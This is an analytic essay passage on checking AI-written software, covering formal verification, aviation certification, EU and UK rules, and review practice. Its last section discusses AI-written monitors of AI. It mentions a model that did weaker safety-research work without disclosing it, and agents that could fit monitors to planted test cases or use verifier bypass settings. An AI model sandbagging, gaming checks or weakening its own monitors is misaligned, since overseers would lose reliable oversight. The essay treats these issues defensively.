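Searching works best when the agent can demonstrate the bug it suspects. For example, an agent that suspects a file name is passed to the shell can try a name containing a semicolon followed by a command. If the server runs the command, nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. In Yang's test, Opus 5 suspected a bug in yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, so it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the code on them. The code found the video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. A maintainer can repeat such a test in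 minutes instead of having to refute a written argument.

We can't judge AI reviewers well by the number of flaws they find unless we also know how many of their reports were wrong. The record so far is mixed. The curl project received few real reports in 2025 but many more good ones by spring 2026.

AI can also help remove false alarms. Static analysis tools produce long lists of warnings, most of which may be harmless. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of using a model to sort such warnings from a company's software, and the best was right in 93 to 94 percent of cases.

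How useful 94 percent accuracy is depends on how many of the warnings are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are real and the model classifies 94 percent of each kind correctly. It keeps 94 real warnings and 54 false ones, so a programmer has 148 to read instead of 1,000, and nearly two thirds of them are real. It also discards 6 real warnings. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a program that discarded every warning would be 90 percent accurate but miss every real bug. The method saves a lot of reading, but it can't find bugs that the analysis tool missed.

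No search can show that it has found every bug, but comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many are left. Suppose one model finds 40 bugs in a program, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's bugs, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the bugs, which would put the total at about 100. Together the models found 70, which leaves about 30. If the models tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same others, they leave more bugs behind, and the larger overlap also makes the estimate too low.

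### Proving one small function

Formal verification is the only one of these methods that covers every possible input. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as code, a specification that defines what "correct" means, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Here is the online shop's delivery rule in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amounts are in cents.

```dafny
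method DeliveryFee(total: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires total >= 0
  ensures total >= 5000 ==> fee == 0
  ensures total < 5000 ==> fee == 490
{
  if total > 5000 { fee := 0; }
  else { fee := 490; }
}
```

The `requires` line gives the condition the function's input must meet, and the `ensures` lines give the conditions its result must meet. The arrow means "implies". The code in braces contains the original mistake.

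The verifier checks each path through the function separately. If the total is above 5,000, the fee is 0, as the first promise requires, and the second promise doesn't apply. Otherwise the total is at most 5,000 and the fee is 490. This breaks the first promise when the total is exactly 5,000, because the fee should then be 0. The verifier reports that the first promise can fail, even though nobody thought of testing an order of exactly 50 euros.

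With `>=` in place of `>`, the second path contains only totals below 5,000, and the fee of 490 is correct for all of them. The two paths cover every total, so the proof shows that the fee is always correct, which no number of tests could do.

Real programs are harder to verify because they contain loops, which can run any number of times. Take a function that searches a list from the beginning for a name. To prove that it never misses the name, the verifier needs a statement that stays true at every step, such as "the name is not among the entries checked so far". It is true at the start, when the function has checked nothing, and each step keeps it true. So if the function reaches the end, the name isn't in the list. Inventing such statements used to take a specialist, but AI can now do it. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the verifier rejects any statement that doesn't hold.

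### How cheap proof has become

In 2024, according to LeadDev, the best model could supply the hints that Dafny needed to verify about 68 percent of a collection of more than 750 programs. That result is now very old, and the clearest sign of what models can do today comes from mathematics, where AI agents have translated very long human proofs into a form that a computer can check line by line.

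In September 2026, dozens of agents under one researcher at Anthropic produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). By November, Anthropic had reported that its newest model did the same in 30 hours, though the second run may have been able to draw on the first. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

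Proofs on that scale would have been infeasible for a software company a few years ago. As recently as April, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that formal verification was beyond most teams because it takes specialized skill. That is quickly ceasing to be true, at least for writing the proofs.

But it is easier in mathematics than for most software to check that the statement being proved is the right one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof is very long, but anyone who knows school algebra can read the statement and see that it is the right one. A specification for payroll software has to include tax rules, sick leave and what happens when somebody changes jobs in the middle of a month.

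Formal verification therefore saves the most human effort where the specification is much shorter than the code. A fast sorting program may run to hundreds of lines, while its specification needs only two conditions. For the delivery fee, the specification is as long as the function, so a reviewer might as well read the function itself. LeadDev reports that companies have mostly used formal methods in fields such as aerospace, cryptography and hardware design. One reason is that failures in these fields have serious consequences. Another is probably that engineers can often say exactly what a cryptographic function must do.

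Researchers are now working on both proof and specification. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) is about proofs for ordinary code, while *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) evaluates how well agents turn informal requirements into formal specifications. Specification is harder to grade, because no program can check whether a specification matches what a customer meant.

### What a proof leaves open

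A proof can be valid even if the specification is wrong. The Dafny function doesn't account for vouchers. If the shop passes it the total before the voucher discount, but the manager meant the total after it, some customers will get free delivery when they shouldn't.

A specification can also be too weak. If an agent had written only that the fee must be either 0 or 490, a function that charged every customer 4.90 euros would satisfy it. A contradictory assumption is worse. If the `requires` line required a total both above and below 5,000, no order could meet it, so the promises would never apply and the verifier would accept any code. Logicians call such a proof vacuous, and *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines how AI-written verified code can fail despite its proof.

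When an agent writes both the specification and the code, a person has to check the specification. Concrete examples are a good way to do this, because the manager can say what an order of exactly 50 euros should cost, or one of 55 euros with a 10-euro voucher, without reading Dafny. A team can also break the code on purpose, for instance by changing the fee to 480. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

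Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the program. The Dafny function takes a whole number of cents, but the real shop gets the total from a database, which might return an outdated figure. Two browser windows might use the same voucher at once. A faulty memory chip can change a number after the function has calculated it correctly. Engineers can add some of these possibilities to the model, which makes the specification longer, but somebody has to think of them first. A proof about one of the two routers that stopped American air traffic would not have prevented the failure unless it had also described the other router.

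Attackers look for these gaps. Even if a proof had established that OpenClaw checked display names correctly for every possible name, anyone could still have got in by changing their own.

Finally, formal proof depends on trusting the tools. The verifier might contain a bug, and so might the compiler that turns the proven code into a running program. Lean, which many mathematicians use, reduces the risk of a verifier bug by having one small program check every step of a proof, so that only this program has to be right. Dafny relies on a larger automatic solver, which makes proofs easier to write but leaves more code to trust.

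Bugs in verifiers used to matter little because a person writing an honest proof was unlikely to hit one. An agent that tries thousands of proofs until one passes is much more likely to hit one, and the result looks the same as a real proof. Dafny also has settings that let programmers bypass the check. One declares a statement true without proof, another turns off verification for part of a program, and a third is for code written outside Dafny, which the verifier has to take on trust. Programmers need these settings for good reasons, such as connecting proven code to an older system. But an agent told to make code pass the verifier could use them too, so a team should search for them automatically and have a person approve each use.

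## Who can oversee infrastructure that AI helps to build

Someone who lets an agent skip part of a proof is responsible for whatever the proof no longer covers. Taking on that responsibility requires more than correct code. For example, if the software that balances a power grid behaves strangely at night, an engineer may have only minutes to decide whether to override it, and needs to know what it was supposed to do in order to decide.

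That engineer needs a record of who or what made each change, a person who understands it, the authority to refuse it and a way to undo it. AI can weaken all four. At Amazon, an ordinary project history would not have shown that an AI tool's advice led to the engineer's error. Some programmers could tell Microsoft's reviewers only that the AI had written the code that way. Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to refuse the deletion of its database, and the backups meant to restore it were lost too.

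A record of responsibility is also different from a record of authorship. If an agent commits its work under a programmer's name, the history still shows whom to ask. But if the company discovers that the agent repeatedly makes a particular mistake, it can't look up the agent's other changes.

### How aviation links code to requirements

Makers of aircraft software have worked under strict rules about evidence for decades. The main standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The FAA accepts it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the agency's safety regulations. A manufacturer that uses the standard has to meet every objective for its software's level, keep evidence for each, and show that evidence to the FAA on request.

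The level depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The coverage rules in the last column come from Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor's guide.

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
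| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No rule |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No rule |

Suppose an agent writes the low-fuel warning for an airliner. The requirement is to warn the crew if fuel is low while the engine is running or the aircraft is in the air. The agent writes:

```python
warn = fuel_low and (engine_on or airborne)
```

The team has to link the requirement to this line, to the tests that check it and to the results of those tests. An inspector can follow the links in either direction, from the requirement to the code or from the code to the reason it exists.

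At Level A, the tests also have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here, out of eight possible combinations:

| Fuel low | Engine running | In the air | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Warning |
| No | Yes | No | No warning |
| Yes | No | No | No warning |
| Yes | No | Yes | Warning |

The top two rows differ only in fuel level, and their results are different. Other pairs of rows isolate the engine and flight conditions in the same way. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* gives an example with six conditions, where 7 tests replace 64.

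The results in the last column have to come from the requirement, not from the code. If the agent had typed `and` where it needed `or`, the top row would fail. Copying the result from the faulty code would hide the error, as it did with the online shop's delivery fee.

Coverage also exposes code that nobody asked for. Suppose the agent adds a line that silences the warning after ten seconds, because many alarms work that way. No test based on the requirements runs that line, so from Level C upward the coverage report shows a gap that somebody has to explain. The team can then add a requirement or delete the line. Level D doesn't require this coverage, so the line could go unnoticed there.

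When a manufacturer modifies approved software, the FAA also asks for a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and what the team has to verify again. Ordinary code reviewers mostly see the changed lines and may never get this information. The analyses slow development, because a team whose agents produce 36 percent more changes has 36 percent more analyses to do, and security repairs have to wait for them too.

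### What the aviation standard takes for granted

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument for why meeting the objectives of the DO-178C standard should produce safe software. It found that the argument treats software as safe if it correctly implements its requirements. This works only because a separate safety process is supposed to have already put everything that matters for safety into those requirements. If the requirements define "low fuel" as an amount too small to reach an airport, a team can follow DO-178C faithfully and still correctly implement the wrong amount.

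They conclude that the standard alone would poorly serve developers who write their own requirements. Many teams that use coding agents are in this position, or a worse one, because the agent drafts the requirements along with the code. Even perfect links between the two would then show only that the agent was consistent.

Holloway and Graydon also often couldn't find out why the standard contains a given objective. The committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about the reasons. This makes the standard hard to adapt to AI. For example, it requires someone other than the author to check certain items. A second copy of the same model might do if the purpose is only to stop authors from approving their own work out of pride or haste. But it is a poor substitute for a second person if the purpose is to have a checker who makes different mistakes,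 since models share many of their errors.

Links between code and requirements have become easy to produce, but *ReqToCode* (2026) observes that AI-generated code usually has none unless a developer adds one. It proposes representing each requirement as an element in the code and making the build fail if new code doesn't refer to one. The check sensibly applies to both people and agents, but it can only confirm that the requirement exists. An agent whose build keeps failing could link the line that silences the low-fuel warning to the low-fuel requirement, and a person would have to notice that the line works against that requirement.

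### Why an AI author is easier to accept than an AI checker

Under DO-178C, a team may rely on a tool without checking its output only if the tool is qualified, meaning that separate evidence shows it works. Of the standard's five qualification levels, the FAA assigns the most demanding to a tool that generates Level A software, and the fourth or fifth to a tool that only checks it. A faulty generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a faulty checker can only miss an existing one. An AI agent that writes code and then approves it can both introduce an error and fail to catch it.

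In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) doubts that AI tools can qualify under the present rules. Charrier, who works for Wind River, which sells software for aircraft and other critical systems, argues that AI results are approximate and vary from run to run, while the rules are written for predictable tools. It is also unclear whether anyone can estimate how often such a tool raises false alarms or misses errors. Charrier wants a person in the loop until the standard changes.

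Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), is more permissive. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, it suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk. The paper sets out an approach rather than a rule, but its logic would let an agent draft aircraft code today, much as a new employee could.

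It would not let the agent replace the people who check that code. Companies would get cheap drafts but still be short of reviewers, which is the more serious problem in Chen and Stratton's data.

A team could have AI write proofs and use a predictable program to check them. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) argue that barely reviewed AI code cannot be certified under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, or the comparable standards for cars and industrial equipment. In their system, a language model drafts Java code, and a series of formal verification tools checks it and sends it back for correction. The system produces the kind of evidence the standards require, and Wei and Zhu call this a step toward certification.

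The developer never has to read the formal models, which makes the method practical for ordinary programmers but also means they lose a chance to notice that a model describes the wrong behavior. Someone still has to compare the model with what the aircraft needs, perhaps using examples such as the four rows above.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Few industries have rules as strict as aviation's. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more software, from phone apps to industrial controllers, and mostly regulates the company that sells it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the act is meant to make manufacturers consider security when they design, develop and maintain a product.

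NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that the Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, and that its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. The European Commission published non-binding guidance in July 2026, and Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

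Suppose a company sells a heating controller whose software an AI agent largely wrote, and learns that attackers are using a flaw in it. The company has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification later, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. The duty falls on the manufacturer even if the agent wrote the faulty code. It doesn't cover ordinary bugs, or flaws that the company repairs before anyone exploits them, according to TechTarget. A company that uses AI to search its own products for flaws therefore doesn't have to report every one it finds.

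The company soon needs to know which of its other products have the same flaw. A list of shared packages won't help if an agent wrote the flaw separately into each product, but a record of what each agent wrote would narrow the search.

Products on sale before December 11, 2027 are generally exempt from the full rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the reporting duty still covers these products, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. That duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and manufacturers don't have to search old products for problems. Teams that have agents rewrite old software may bring it under the full rules if the rewrite counts as a substantial modification.

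The Act leaves a gap for infrastructure because it covers products on the EU market, and banks and power companies write much of their software for their own use. Its effect on AI-written code is also unknown, because the duties that would change how companies develop software are still a year away. Lawfare predicts that barely checked AI code will reach widely used applications and that companies may face legal risks as a result.

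### What Britain's cybersecurity agency advises

Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke about AI coding at a security conference in San Francisco on March 24, 2026. He urged the industry to use it to make software more secure and to develop safeguards quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. Computer Weekly reports that the agency was harsher in a blog post that day, calling the risk "intolerable" for many organizations for now, though it also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm".

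These positions are consistent because Horne thinks human-written software is already in a bad state. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites the agency's finding that defects per line have hardly changed, while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months. If developers refused AI, this trend would continue, and after ten years a system would have about seven times as much code and seven times as many defects.

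Horne also wants AI developers to train their tools from the outset not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. The tests by Sun and colleagues showed that current models don't meet that condition.

How alarming the "intolerable" warning is depends on what "vibe coding" means. Wei and Zhu use the term for accepting AI code with minimal review, while Infosecurity Magazine uses it for AI-assisted development in general. The warning is easy to defend for unreviewed code in a water treatment plant, but much harder to defend for code that has passed an aircraft manufacturer's tests, coverage rules and independent checks.

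### Company rules about who wrote the code

Aviation regulators mostly ask for evidence about the code, and the Cyber Resilience Act holds the manufacturer responsible. Some companies and ministries instead make rules that depend on whether AI was involved.

Rules against AI-assisted code are hard to enforce. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) makes this argument about defense ministries deciding whether to permit such code in the software they buy. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, many participants told to work without AI used it anyway, even though they were being observed. A ministry that buys a finished program has much less chance of finding out whether its developers used AI.

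Extra approval is the best-known rule of this kind. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon added senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, though Amazon denies this. It recommends such reviews for any change that affects revenue, legal compliance or customers, but gives no figures on whether outages became rarer. If every AI-assisted change needed senior review, forty changes a day at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, so one senior engineer would have to skim them or let them wait.

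Seniority may also be the wrong criterion for choosing who signs off. In Qt and OpenStack, reviewers' expertise in the particular module was associated with fewer defects, and a senior engineer from another department may lack that expertise. A sign-off is more useful if the person giving it knows the component and can refuse without missing a target for approval times.

Labels that record AI authorship take almost no effort to add, and they work best for tracing code, like a batch number. If a company learns that one version of a model often passes file names to the shell, it can use the labels to find that version's code and check it first. The label is more useful if it includes the model's version, the task it received and the person who accepted the result. The manual check by Liu and colleagues suggests that labels are reliable where they exist.

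But requiring extra approval for code labelled as AI-written gives programmers a reason to leave the label off. If labelled changes wait two days and unlabelled ones two hours, some people will submit the agent's code under their own name. The company then loses both the extra review and the record of which code AI wrote. Labels would also have missed the one case Amazon has admitted, because it involved no AI-written code.

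### Limits on size and tiers of risk

A limit on the size of code changes applies to everyone and is easy to check automatically. Microsoft reviewers' complaints and Windows defect records both suggest that a limit would help, but only indirectly. A proper test would assign the limit to some teams at random.

An agent can also meet the size limit without making the code easier to review. If it splits a 2,000-line change into twenty readable changes of 100 lines, the reviewer still has to understand all 2,000 lines and can no longer see how they fit together. The limit works better if each part has to make sense and pass its tests on its own.

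Many teams could also copy aviation's tiers. An online shop might let agents release changes to an internal dashboard after automated tests, require one informed reviewer for the product pages, and require two reviewers and a written specification for payments. This leaves reviewers more time for the code that can do the most harm. EASA similarly wants the effort to match both the risk and how much people rely on the AI.

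The weak point is assigning software to the right level. Holloway and Graydon point out that if a team assigns software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level D, critical errors are more likely to get through, however well the team follows the rules for that level. The level a program needs can also change without anyone editing the program. For example, a script that an agent wrote to estimate tomorrow's electricity demand is a convenience at first, but becomes critical when an operator uses it to decide which power station to shut down.

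Judging by LeadDev's survey, few organizations have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and stick to them.

### Does a person still have to read every line?

People who want to keep human review mandatory can point to flaws that no test or proof was designed to catch, such as OpenClaw's reliance on display names. A person can also reject a change because it is a bad idea, and can be held accountable for accepting it. If a proof checker approves a disastrous change, the only people to question are those who chose to rely on it.

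The opposing view is that line-by-line reading already fails as a check on code and will fail more often as the amount of code grows. Many reviewers at Microsoft review code less thoroughly than they want to. An approval from a reviewer who skimmed is arguably worse than none, because others rely on it. EASA similarly warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough, and asks whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

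Both sides would probably agree about the low-fuel warning. Its requirement fits in one sentence, so people can check that sentence and the four test results and leave checking the code to machines. They would disagree about software whose requirements nobody has managed to write down, such as the rules for which support worker may see which customer's address. People read that code partly to discover the requirements, and automated evidence can't replace reading it until somebody has worked them out.

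Reading only the critical code also takes less time than reading everything. Suppose a team merges 20,000 lines a month and a careful reviewer reads 200 an hour. Reading everything takes 100 hours. If a tenth of the code is critical, reading that part takes 10 hours, and the team can spend some of the other 90 on requirements, examples and permissions.

A team that stops reading the rest of the code should still read a random sample of it to find out which faults its automated checks miss. A small sample is weak evidence, because even if ten randomly chosen changes contain no faults, up to 26 percent of all changes could still be faulty (at 95 percent confidence). After 120 clean changes, that limit falls to about 2.5 percent. These figures assume that readers notice every fault, which they don't, but regular practice should at least keep them able to notice some.

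### When AI writes the software that monitors AI

AI companies face a harder version of this problem. They use software to test their models, record what agents do and raise an alarm when one breaks a rule. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new production code, people probably did not write all of the company's monitoring software by hand. A model may therefore have helped to write the program meant to detect its own misbehavior or its successor's.

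Monitoring software written by AI can fail even if the model isn't scheming. Suppose an agent writes a monitor to read the records of agents' work, and the code catches every error and carries on, a style that Harding and Liu both found to be common. If a record is too long to process, the monitor skips it and reports no violations, so the dashboard looks the same as it would if every agent had behaved well. A crash at a shop's checkout would at least lead customers to complain, but a missing alert gives nobody a reason to.

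Developers can't assume that a model works equally hard on every task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

Planting violations is a good way to check a monitor, because it works even if nobody can read all of the monitor's code. If the monitor silently skips a tenth of all records, 50 violations planted at random among them have a more than 99 percent chance of exposing the fault. The agent that writes the monitor should not have access to the planted violations, since it could then write code that recognizes those cases and little else. The violations also have to vary, because 50 short records would not reveal that the monitor skips long ones.

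A company can roll back a bad new monitor more safely if it keeps the old one running. Both versions read the same records for a few weeks, and a person investigates every case where only one of them raises an alarm. This can't find violations that both versions miss, which is a concern if the same model wrote both. A small, simple monitor that people wrote and fully understand would be a better second version, even if it catches fewer violations.

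The authority to refuse is the hardest part of oversight for a company to supply from inside. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that can ask for any of its evidence. At an AI company, the engineers who doubt a monitor usually have the same employer as the people waiting to release the model. Those engineers are in a much stronger position if someone outside the company can inspect the results of the planted violations, including the violations the monitor missed.
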